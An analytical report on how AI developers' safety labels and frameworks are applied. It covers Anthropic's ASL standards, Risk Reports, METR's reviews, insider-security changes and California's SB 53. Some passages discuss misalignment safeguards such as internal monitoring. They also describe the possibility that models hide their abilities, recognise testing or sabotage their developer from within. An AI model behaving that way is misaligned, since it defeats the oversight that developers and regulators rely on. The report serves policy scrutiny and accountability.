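When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it promised to meet the reporting requirement of the AI R&D-4 threshold for later, more capable frontier models, whether or not they crossed it. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 fulfils that promise. It argues that the risk of the model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe is "very low but not negligible". The threshold's other requirement, ASL-3 security, was already in place. Anthropic therefore took the measures required for a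 model that crosses AI R&D-4, while publicly finding that Opus 4.6 had not. It had also taken the measures for a crossed threshold with Opus 4 and CBRN-3, but had left open whether that model crossed it. A reader could not tell from the safeguards alone whether Anthropic had found that a model was below the threshold or had left the question open.

In the 2025 system card, Anthropic calls the junior-researcher threshold "ASL-4 autonomy". A statement that Anthropic "ruled out ASL-4" for autonomy is therefore a finding that the model could not replace a junior researcher, not a finding about ASL-4 safeguards.

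The ASL-3 label on Opus 4.6 is also easy to misread as a finding that the model had crossed CBRN-3, because Anthropic wrote that it had applied ASL-3 protections "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities". The blog post *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* approves of the model's release "as an ASL-3 model" but warns that Anthropic's assessment process is breaking down. In its September 2026 summary for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still found it difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passed the equivalent threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. The same question had prompted the first ASL-3 label, on Opus 4, sixteen months earlier.

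### OpenAI's "High capability"

One possible remedy is a label that refers only to capability. OpenAI's counterpart to the RSP, the Preparedness Framework, uses "High" and "Critical" as levels of capability and sets out separately which safeguards each level requires. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help people with basic relevant training create known threats, which is close to CBRN-3.

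In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse websites and run software to complete tasks for a user. The company treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry and turned on the matching safeguards. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it chose this classification as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

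OpenAI's label, "High capability", is unlikely to be mistaken for the name of a set of safeguards. But it is more misleading than ASL-3 when applied as a precaution. "Opus 4 is under the ASL-3 Standard" is true whatever the model can do, whereas "ChatGPT agent has High capability" states something OpenAI had not established. The accurate wording is that OpenAI treats the model as High, but a headline or a procurement form can easily leave out "treats".

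Anthropic has faced the same difficulty since 2026, when it began to describe models by the weapons threat they might pose. CB-1 is its name for the threshold on help with known chemical or biological weapons. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would deploy Claude Opus 4.7 "under CB-1 capabilities", which makes an ability sound like a safeguard. Its summaries from that autumn say more clearly that it is "treating" Claude Opus 5.5 and other models as having CB-1 capabilities. Anthropic says it does this for Opus 5.5 because the model is broadly as capable as earlier models that it had "conservatively treated" the same way. A model can therefore be treated as having CB-1 capabilities because it is comparable to an earlier one, even if nobody found that the earlier model crossed the threshold.

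## Comparing the model's capabilities with the protection in force

A reader who has the capability finding can compare it with the safeguards the developer applies. The simplest way is to take one threshold and check whether the model has crossed it and whether the stronger safeguards are in place.

| | ASL-3 protection in force | ASL-3 protection not in force |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold crossed | Dangerous ability with matching safeguards. An "ASL-3 model" in every sense. | Dangerous ability with safeguards that are too weak. An "ASL-3 model" in the 2023 sense, because its abilities call for ASL-3 measures. |
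| Threshold not crossed | More protection than the ability calls for. An "ASL-3 model" in the sense many writers now use, because ASL-3 safeguards apply. | Ordinary ability with ordinary safeguards. Not an "ASL-3 model". |

The phrase "ASL-3 model" fits three of the four cells, including the dangerous one at the top right, where the model's capabilities call for more protection than it has. A journalist could accurately list that model and a harmless, heavily guarded one together as ASL-3 models.

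The rows describe the model itself, and the developer may not know which row a model belongs in. Anthropic, for example, could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. It applied ASL-3 protections, which kept the model in the left-hand column, where either row is tolerable. The drawback of this approach is that some models will have safeguards they didn't need.

Each threshold needs separate grids for misuse and theft. Heron, the invented model from earlier, had only ASL-2 security from April until June, although its required standard was ASL-3 the whole time. It may have been in the dangerous cell for theft during those months.

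### What to look up about the protection

Deployment and security need separate entries because their requirements differ. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) requires ASL-3 deployment safeguards to withstand persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question, and ASL-3 security to leave the weights "highly protected" against theft by non-state attackers. The ASL-2 requirements are much weaker, since deployment measures only have to make misuse less common and security only has to stop most opportunistic attackers.

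The plans that Anthropic published in October 2024 give an idea of the ASL-3 safeguards. On the deployment side, a classifier would update its score while the model was still writing an answer. A small, cheap model would later scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. If engineers could not fix a new jailbreak at once, they could change the model's instructions in the meantime. On the security side, employees would get only temporary access to the weights, and would need a hardware key, a stated reason and another person's approval. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights to detect intruders and to sweep its offices for surveillance devices.

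A reader should next check which kinds of misuse the safeguards cover. Anthropic designed the ASL-3 deployment safeguards mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A bank learns very little from "ASL-3" about whether criminals could use a model to break into its systems. The coverage should also be wider for a model that can help experts make novel weapons.

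The ASL-3 security standard does not cover some important attackers. Version 2.2 reserves protection against theft by "state-level adversaries" for ASL-4, which Anthropic had not yet specified. Since May 2025, the ASL-3 standard has also excluded sophisticated insiders. ASL-3 security therefore does not assure a government that a model is protected from theft by a foreign intelligence service.

Some users may be exempt from the classifiers. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic proposed to relax the safeguards for certain partners, such as safety testers, and to compensate by first checking that they were trustworthy and that their work was beneficial. This is sensible for a vaccine laboratory whose legitimate questions would otherwise set off the filters, but it means that a particular customer's account can lack the ASL-3 classifiers that protect the public product. An auditor would want to know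 how many accounts are exempt and who approved them.

Interim measures, which version 2.2 required until the ASL-3 safeguards were ready, are the hardest to place in the grid. They may be quite effective, but they aren't the ASL-3 Standard. The record should list the measures, the date they began and the date the full safeguards replaced them.

The comparison needs a date. Since 2026, the main source has been the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires each report to describe the mitigations for every model it covers as of a fixed date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic may change its practices afterwards, provided it tracks noteworthy changes and reports them, generally in the next Risk Report. The latest report may therefore be several months out of date. For older models, Anthropic's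 February 2026 Risk Report has an appendix on "ASL-2 and ASL-3 protection levels" and lists all Claude models by release date.

### Why one number cannot state the requirement

AI R&D-4, the junior-researcher threshold in version 2.2, required a mixture of safeguards that no single ASL describes.

| Threshold in version 2.2 | Deployment | Security | Written safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | ASL-3 | ASL-3 | Not required |
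| CBRN-4 | ASL-4 expected | ASL-4 expected | Not mentioned |
| AI R&D-4 | No increase required | ASL-3 | Required |
| AI R&D-5 | No increase specified | At least ASL-4 | Expected |

The written case concerns models that pursue misaligned goals. Anthropic planned to base it on evidence about the model's abilities, its alignment, and mitigations such as monitoring.

The combination makes sense given how such a model could do harm. Someone who steals it gains the equivalent of many junior AI researchers, so the weights need protection. A customer who asks the model to debug an experiment is doing nothing that a weapons classifier should block. The remaining danger is that the model might act against its developer while doing research inside the company. Anthropic acknowledged that its two kinds of standard did not yet address this danger, and said that future risks, such as an AI system that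 tries to subvert its operators' goals, might require changes to the framework.

"Requires ASL-3" could therefore refer to the CBRN-3 combination, the AI R&D-4 combination or, for a model that had crossed both thresholds, everything in both rows. An auditor who expected the full ASL-3 Standard for a model that had crossed only AI R&D-4 would report classifiers as missing when the policy never required them. A more dangerous mistake would be to confirm the ASL-3 security and never ask for the safety case.

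ASL-3 security also isn't enough to tell which threshold prompted it. Anthropic set an earlier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. It aimed to meet the ASL-3 Security Standard, or be close, by the time a model reached that checkpoint. A model could therefore have ASL-3 security because of its software skills even if it was well below both AI R&D-4 and CBRN-3.

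### Anthropic's plans and its recommendations since 2026

In version 2.2, each capability threshold led to one set of required safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) instead has a table that lists each threshold with Anthropic's own plan and its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations are often stronger than the plan, and Anthropic writes that it cannot "unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following them.

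The row on novel chemical and biological weapons shows how far apart the two can be.

| Column | Content in version 3.1 |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The model can significantly help attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, make and use weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 |
| Anthropic's plan | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use; research on the most worrying routes to such weapons, which Anthropic shares with policymakers |
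| Industry-wide recommendation | A strong argument that neither use of the product nor theft of the weights makes such an attack significantly more likely; probably security close to RAND SL4 |

If a model crosses this threshold and Anthropic does what it has promised, the classifiers will block a wider range of questions and policymakers will receive a briefing. The weights, however, may have no more than ASL-3 security, which is meant to stop non-state attackers. Under the recommendation, even attackers with plenty of money and staff should be unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic could therefore keep its promise while the model remains less secure than Anthropic thinks such a model should be. A reader needs to record this gap, which the phrase "maintains ASL-3 protections" conceals.

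Anthropic appears to recognise the gap. In the row on known chemical and biological weapons, it expects to meet the industry-wide recommendation continuously, although it won't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. It makes a similar forecast in the row on sabotage by AI systems, but none in the row on novel weapons.

The threshold has changed since then, while the plan and the recommendation for it have stayed the same. In version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace the scarce human experts who are now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs from leading universities. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Replacing such a specialist is a more demanding test than giving "significant" help, but the damage now only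 has to be comparable to COVID-19, whereas version 3.1 required far more. A finding that a model was below the threshold in April 2026 therefore can't simply be reused in a statement made in December.

Anthropic separates its plan from its recommendations because, it argues, the total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused to build stronger safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The argument may justify releasing a model with weaker protection than Anthropic recommends, but it doesn't make that protection adequate, because a stolen model is just as useful to the thief whatever other companies are doing.

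The policy places some checks on this reasoning. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. A regulator can look for that approval as a sign that Anthropic is relying on the comparison.

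### Protection in the August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, with a coverage date of 15 July. It rates the risk that remains after safeguards, so a rating of "low" could mean that the models can't do much harm, that the safeguards are strong, or some of both.

The most concrete disclosure about protection was that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic first released a model with these classifiers at the start of that period. The 133 million contractor chats average roughly 400,000 a day over the eleven months.

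During that time, Anthropic described Opus 4 and several later models as deployed under ASL-3. That was a fair description of the classifiers for the public, but contractors used the models without this central ASL-3 safeguard. Because Anthropic had never ruled out that Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3, the contractors' conversations may have belonged in the dangerous cell of the grid. Contractors are a smaller and more easily identified group than the public, which probably limited the danger. Still, version 2.2 had defined deployment standards as covering Anthropic's internal users as well as its customers, so a reader had no reason to expect an exception this large.

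Nobody outside Anthropic could have found the gap by testing the public product, and the company had not noticed it earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). As a result, Anthropic revised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons to a rating no higher than "low". This is a good reason to ask which users and access routes a safeguard covers, even when nobody has granted an exemption.

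In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi found some of the disclosures "rather alarming" but took a moderately positive view, provided Anthropic had not left out the worst, because it had not been obliged to reveal so much. That is a reasonable way to weigh the report. The admission about the classifiers makes Anthropic's candour more credible, but it is also a reason to trust the company's earlier descriptions of its safeguards less.

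In the report, Anthropic makes eight claims to argue that the risk from misalignment is low. It lists no safeguard against misalignment that a reader could check off, as they could the classifiers. Some claims are about the models, which Anthropic considers unlikely to have strong abilities that they can hide, and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is pervasive and unnoticed. Others are about the safeguards, which it considers "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from misalignment that is pervasive and unknown.

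The safeguards include automated monitoring of what models do inside the company, isolated environments for training and testing, reviews of code changes, and security for the weights. Much of the monitoring happens after a model has acted, so it can detect that the model did something wrong but can't always prevent it. Anthropic also lists ways the argument could fail. For example, models may be better at hiding their abilities than it believes, or may recognise more often that they are being tested.

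These internal safeguards matter most for models without customers. The August report covers an unreleased system called Model 2, which is more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic has no plans to release it. Classifiers on a public product don't protect against a model that is used only inside the company, so Model 2's capabilities have to be compared with the security of its weights and the controls on its internal use.

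### METR's review of the misalignment rating

In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk from misalignment was low as of July, as Anthropic had said. They attributed the low risk mainly to the limits of the models' capabilities, and much less to the safeguards or to training that had made the models well aligned.

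METR was describing models near the bottom row of the grid. They were fairly safe because they could not yet do enough damage, and they would have been even with mediocre safeguards. A rating based on limited capabilities stops applying as models improve. By November, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2, and METR's agreement about the July models doesn't cover it.

METR was much more critical of the evidence about protection. It called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk if it existed. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report would therefore probably have overestimated the protection in force.

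Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report and did not have the employee-like access that Anthropic has since given to METR staff. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. The lack of access makes METR's agreement with the rating weaker evidence than a full investigation would have provided. METR's criticism is harder to dismiss, because METR was judging whether Anthropic's own case was convincing and had read that case.

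### The AI research threshold in late 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic announced for the first time that it had met the current policy's threshold for automated AI research, which is much higher than AI R&D-4. Under version 3.4, Anthropic meets this threshold if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons probably related to automation.

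The second route requires progress at double the normal rate. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling researchers' productivity might speed up progress by much less.

Version 3.4 also made this route harder than in version 3.1. The new pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation is substantially responsible, rather than more staff or computing power. "Plausible" is a fairly low standard of proof, so meeting the threshold doesn't establish that AI caused the acceleration.

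Several statements followed one another within a few weeks:

| Date | Statement | What it was about |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November | METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning threshold | Models that existed in July |
| Before 10 November | Anthropic's prospectus warns that it "may imminently meet" the threshold | The company's near future |
| 9 November | Anthropic writes that Mythos 5.2 has not met the threshold, but calls this uncertain | One released model |
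| 10 November | Anthropic's amended prospectus reports that it has met the threshold | Its rate of progress and expected future models |
| 30 November | Anthropic's chief executive announces a pause in the general release of new advanced models | What Anthropic will release |

The statements of 9 and 10 November, which Zinner compared, are compatible because Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it observes *or expects* the doubled pace. So on the grid, the finding applies to models that Anthropic expects to build, and not to the existing models covered by any protection in force. Making the finding early is an advantage if the company uses the time to strengthen its safeguards before the new models arrive.

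Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), a wire story of 5 November, reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as in the previous year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that it could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

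The determination did not bring a new ASL into force, though press coverage could easily have suggested that it did. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news item, relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had "activated" part of its RSP just before its stock market listing. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it put a defined standard into force for a particular model. In November 2026, by contrast, it announced that it had met a threshold for which the policy lists a set of company projects.

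Anthropic had begun or finished several of these projects before November. By April 2026 it had launched ambitious research projects on security, which it also plans to complete. Another project was to find jailbreaks more effectively than all the participants in its public reward programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, with an automated system. Anthropic compared the system with reward programmes run between April and September. The result concerns classifiers for biological weapons, so it offers little protection against the dangers of automated research.

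The plan also calls for comprehensive logs of all critical AI development. Anthropic would use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or models. This would address the danger more directly, and METR had found Anthropic's existing monitoring in this area weaker than it looked from outside. The remaining items are systematic alignment assessments and Risk Reports with at least one outside reviewer. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's commitment at this threshold is to pursue the relevant goals on its roadmap. Anthropic calls these public goals and "not hard commitments".

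The industry-wide recommendation for the same threshold is far more demanding. A developer should be able to argue that even teams backed by leading states could not use its models or stolen weights to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. This would probably require security close to RAND SL4. The developer should also be able to withstand malicious insiders, including its chief executive. Anthropic has not guaranteed that it will meet this standard.

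One clause in version 3.4 could make the recommendation an obligation. It applies if Anthropic has developed or is about to develop a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, and must delay development and deployment as needed. Given the November determination, the first condition seems close to being met. The second is much harder to establish because it depends on what competitors are doing in private.

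Anthropic must also obtain a full external review when a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a highly capable model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. Read literally, this rule did not apply to the November filing, because Anthropic had concluded that the company met the threshold but Mythos 5.2 did not. Even so, Anthropic had already given METR a private version of the August report and other non-public data for METR's November review.

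The most visible change came on 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive announced the release pause that Eadicicco reported. His accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposed laws that would include "speed limits" on AI systems improving themselves, such as a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. He described Anthropic's own measures as voluntary first steps that it hoped to formalise over time. The pause limits what customers can use, but it does not by itself stop Anthropic from using new models for its own research, which is the source of the danger described in the threshold.

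## Judging a claim that a developer complied

A company that writes "we comply with ASL-3" is claiming that it assessed the model correctly, chose the right standard for what it found, met that standard, and did so by the time its policy required. Each of these claims can fail separately. Heron's developer assessed its model fairly and chose ASL-3, but met the security half of the standard two months after release, so it complied on time only if it had adequate interim measures in place for those two months.

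### Evidence for each claim

The table follows version 2.2 of the RSP, under which Anthropic first applied ASL-3.

| Claim | Main evidence | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic assessed the model correctly | The Capability Report, with test results and experts' feedback | Senior management, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust; most staff and the public get summaries |
| It chose the right standard | The policy and the capability finding | Anyone, unless the wording is ambiguous |
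| It met the standard | The Safeguards Report, results of attacks by hired testers, security audits | The same insiders; outsiders can test the public product but not the security |
| It met the standard in time | Dates of the capability decision, the safeguards decision and any interim measures | Mostly insiders; the public knows the release date and the policy's effective date |

The easiest claim to check is that the developer chose the right standard, because anyone can look up which safeguards the policy requires for each finding. But where the policy is "unintentionally ambiguous", Anthropic follows the judgement of its chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer and aims to clarify the wording in the next version. The same two people make the final decisions on capabilities and safeguards, so they can interpret a rule while deciding whether the company has followed it.

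An outsider can check whether the assessment's conclusion follows from the published results, as with Claude Sonnet 4's virology scores. It is much harder to judge from a summary whether Anthropic ran the tests well. Some Anthropic employees receive a minimally redacted version of each report so that they can raise technical concerns, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously.

Even with full access, an auditor might struggle to decide whether Anthropic met the standard. For deployment, the company must show that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to get seriously dangerous help consistently from its generally available systems. According to a footnote, the policy sets no number of testing hours and no pass mark, so two competent auditors could disagree about the same results. The security standard is more specific in places. For example, Anthropic expects that meeting it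 will require roughly 5 to 10 per cent of employees to work on security or related tasks. But for audits, Anthropic must "develop plans", so an auditor who found a good plan but no completed audit could not easily call that a breach.

In its glossary, Anthropic describes the Safeguards Report as covering the "planned implementation" of safeguards, so a signed report doesn't prove that every control is running. Management must reapprove the safeguards at least once a year, so an auditor should ask for the date of the latest approval.

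Version 2.2 also provides for an outside review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A clean review would show that the right people received and signed the right reports, but the review could easily miss a fault like the eleven months in which the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations. Anthropic has since strengthened outside review somewhat. According to its update log, version 3.2, from April 2026, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of a Risk Report and requires the Trust to approve the reviewer.

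A developer can miss a deadline and still comply. If the ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed interim measures that gave "the same level of assurance", such as moving the weights to an isolated network. If Anthropic couldn't put such measures in place, it had to withdraw the model from use if it had missed the deployment standard, or delete the weights if it had missed the security standard. An auditor therefore needs to see the interim plan, which went to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

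Anthropic has admitted to some small breaches. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the RSP and reported four shortfalls:

- It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- Some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step.
- It had replaced some placeholder tests without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring.
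- In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. The late evaluations were the clearest breach and probably the least important. The weaker tests matter more, because they can make a model look less capable than it is, and an outsider could hardly have discovered them. Anthropic responded partly by tracking compliance better and partly by relaxing its rules. It extended the testing interval to six months and dropped the fixed safety margin. Because a company can improve its compliance record by changing its rules rather than its behavior, a claim of compliance needs to state which version of the rules it refers to.

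### The promise to define the next level

In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it built ASL-3 models, so that rules for the next model would be in place without having to define every level at the outset. The most precise wording is in its list of initial commitments: "We commit to define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models", which a note in brackets explains as "before continuing training beyond when ASL-3 evaluations are triggered". Elsewhere Anthropic committed more loosely "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3".

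Whether Claude Opus 4 triggered this promise depends on what "ASL-3 model" means.

| Meaning of "ASL-3 model" | Did Opus 4 trigger the promise? |
|---|---|
| A model whose abilities merit ASL-3 measures, as Anthropic defined it in 2023 | Unknown, because Anthropic could not rule out that it had crossed the threshold |
| A model that has triggered the ASL-3 evaluations, as in the bracketed explanation | Arguably, because some results were above the warning lines |
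| A model under ASL-3 safeguards, as many writers now use the phrase | Yes |

The promise takes effect earliest under the bracketed explanation. Anthropic had designed its 2023 evaluations to give a warning slightly before a model became dangerous, so a model could trigger the promise while still below the threshold. But in version 2.0 Anthropic replaced those fixed evaluations with an overall argument about each model's abilities. By the time it tested Opus 4, no single result could settle whether "ASL-3 evaluations" had been triggered.

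Anthropic dropped the promise in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, about two months before it released Opus 4. In the changelog, Anthropic said that keeping it would needlessly complicate the policy because its thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This reason has some merit, since the thresholds for weapons and for AI research already called for different combinations of safeguards. But Anthropic could have promised to define the next threshold and its tests separately for each danger, without grouping them into levels.

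The removal was public but easy to miss. The summary in Anthropic's update log describes version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentions the new commitment but not the one it replaced. To learn of the removal, a reader had to open the policy and go to the changelog at the end.

On the day Anthropic released Opus 4, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* claimed that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how ASLs worked. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, saying that changes need the board's approval after consultation with the Trust. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the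 original promise had also covered detailed "warning sign evaluations", which the policy lacked.

Anthropic's appeal to the October 2024 revision is not very convincing. If that revision had ended the promise, the company would have had no reason to announce five months later that it was dropping the promise. The reply about thresholds is stronger. By May 2025 Anthropic had defined the CBRN-4 threshold and tested Opus 4 against it, with published rule-out lines for several tests. So it had done much of what the precise wording required, although not in the policy itself. The looser promise to "define ASL-4" is harder to call fulfilled, because Anthropic had not yet specified the ASL-4 safeguards.

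The release complied on this point with the policy in force, which no longer contained the promise. Whether Anthropic broke the promise earlier depends on when its tests of Opus 4 first gave a warning and whether it had defined the ASL-4 evaluations by then. If the warning came before 31 March 2025 and Anthropic hadn't yet defined the evaluations, it should have stopped training until it had.

### The change to insider security

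Anthropic made its second change even closer to the release. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, changed a footnote about insiders, meaning people inside the company who might steal the weights. On 22 May, the company announced that it had activated ASL-3 for Opus 4.

In version 2.1, Anthropic promised controls to "mitigate most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, it promised to mitigate "basic insider risk" and excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

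"Sophisticated" is misleading here because the new footnote defines it by access rather than skill. A sophisticated insider is anyone, even an unskilled employee, who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. A basic insider has neither persistent nor temporary access, so a skilled hacker in another department counts as basic. The definitions overlap, because an employee who could request temporary access but hasn't done so fits both.

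| Potential thief | ASL-3 security in version 2.1 | ASL-3 security in version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside criminals, terrorists and corporate spies | Covered | Covered |
| Employee without access to systems that process the weights, acting alone | Covered | Covered |
| Employee with such access, acting alone | Covered, under a promise to mitigate "most" insider risk | Not covered |
| Employee working for a state | Not covered if highly sophisticated | Not covered |
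| State programme that specifically targets Anthropic | Not covered | Not covered |

The main loss of coverage was for employees with access who act on their own. Less changed for insiders working for a state, because version 2.1 had already excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and gave "insider compromise" as an example of their methods. The main text of both versions lists "internal employees" among the attackers that ASL-3 covers, so a reader who skipped the footnote would not have noticed the change.

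Anthropic gave a separate reason for each threshold that called for ASL-3 security. For CBRN-3, it feared that large numbers of people would gain access to an unguarded model, and thought this was more likely to result from a jailbreak that works on almost any request than from theft. It added that relatively few employees might be capable of stealing the weights. For AI R&D-4, it argued that the danger generally came from AI systems sabotaging the company from within and did not depend on theft.

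Critics doubted that the change was minor. Anthropic had not disclosed how many employees could get access to systems that process the weights, and they might be a large share of its technical staff. Criminal groups often break in by taking over an employee's account. Anthropic still promised to be highly protected against such groups, but it is hard to see how it could be without guarding against misuse of those employees' access.

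The critics also disputed Anthropic's reasons. One thief can publish or sell a copy, so many people could end up with the model even if few are able to steal it. A model that can do a junior researcher's work could also help a careless or hostile developer catch up. Anthropic's argument about AI R&D-4 is the weaker of the two. ASL-3 security was the only ASL requirement for that threshold, and it would be odd to require protection against theft if theft hardly mattered. The argument about CBRN-3 is more reasonable, at least for an insider who keeps the stolen copy private.

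The timing also raised a suspicion that Anthropic changed the footnote because it could not comply. Anthropic had to meet ASL-3 security, or have equivalent interim measures, once it concluded that it could not rule out CBRN-3. If it reached that conclusion before 14 May, the stricter footnote applied for a time. But the change could also be innocent. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, or it might have reached its conclusion only after the revision.

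Anthropic's announcement of 22 May therefore supports the claim that it met ASL-3 security as defined in version 2.2, but not that it would have met the version 2.1 standard. To find out whether the company was ever in breach, an auditor would need the date of the capability decision and any interim plan approved before 14 May.

### What SB 53 requires

Obsolete pointed out in 2025 that Anthropic judged its own compliance with the RSP, and that a breach carried no penalty beyond damage to its reputation. That changed in January 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, calls it the first American law regulating developers of frontier (the most advanced) AI models.

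*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes two main duties that the law places on major AI companies. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they will prevent catastrophic risks, and then follow it. They must also not make misleading statements about their compliance. The law defines catastrophic risks as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Penalties depend on how serious a violation is and how long it lasts, and could reach millions of dollars.

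The law lets a developer decide most of what its safety framework says, so the framework's wording largely determines what the developer has to do. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a low minimum standard, because a company may choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. A company may publish several safety documents, so a regulator should first establish which one the company has adopted as its framework under the law.

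An ambiguous term makes this duty uncertain. Suppose a developer promises "hardened security for every ASL-3 model" in its framework. If the phrase means a model that has crossed a threshold, the promise might not cover a model under precautionary safeguards. If it means any model with ASL-3 safeguards, the promise is nearly circular, because a model without hardened security would not count as an ASL-3 model. A regulator would have to persuade a court to adopt a reading under which the developer had broken its promise.

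Ambiguity also weakens the ban on misleading statements, since a company can argue that "we complied" was true under its own interpretation. The law may give developers a reason to write vaguely, because precise promises are easier to enforce. Version 2.2 of the RSP lets the chief executive settle ambiguities. The chief executive's reading then determines what the company does, but a court might not accept it.

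### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The problem arose within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" on the Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company was treating the model as High as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that it reached the threshold. The model was the first to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its cyber evaluations, though OpenAI regards passing them as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating.

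The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and so possibly SB 53. According to the group, a High rating in cybersecurity required special safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

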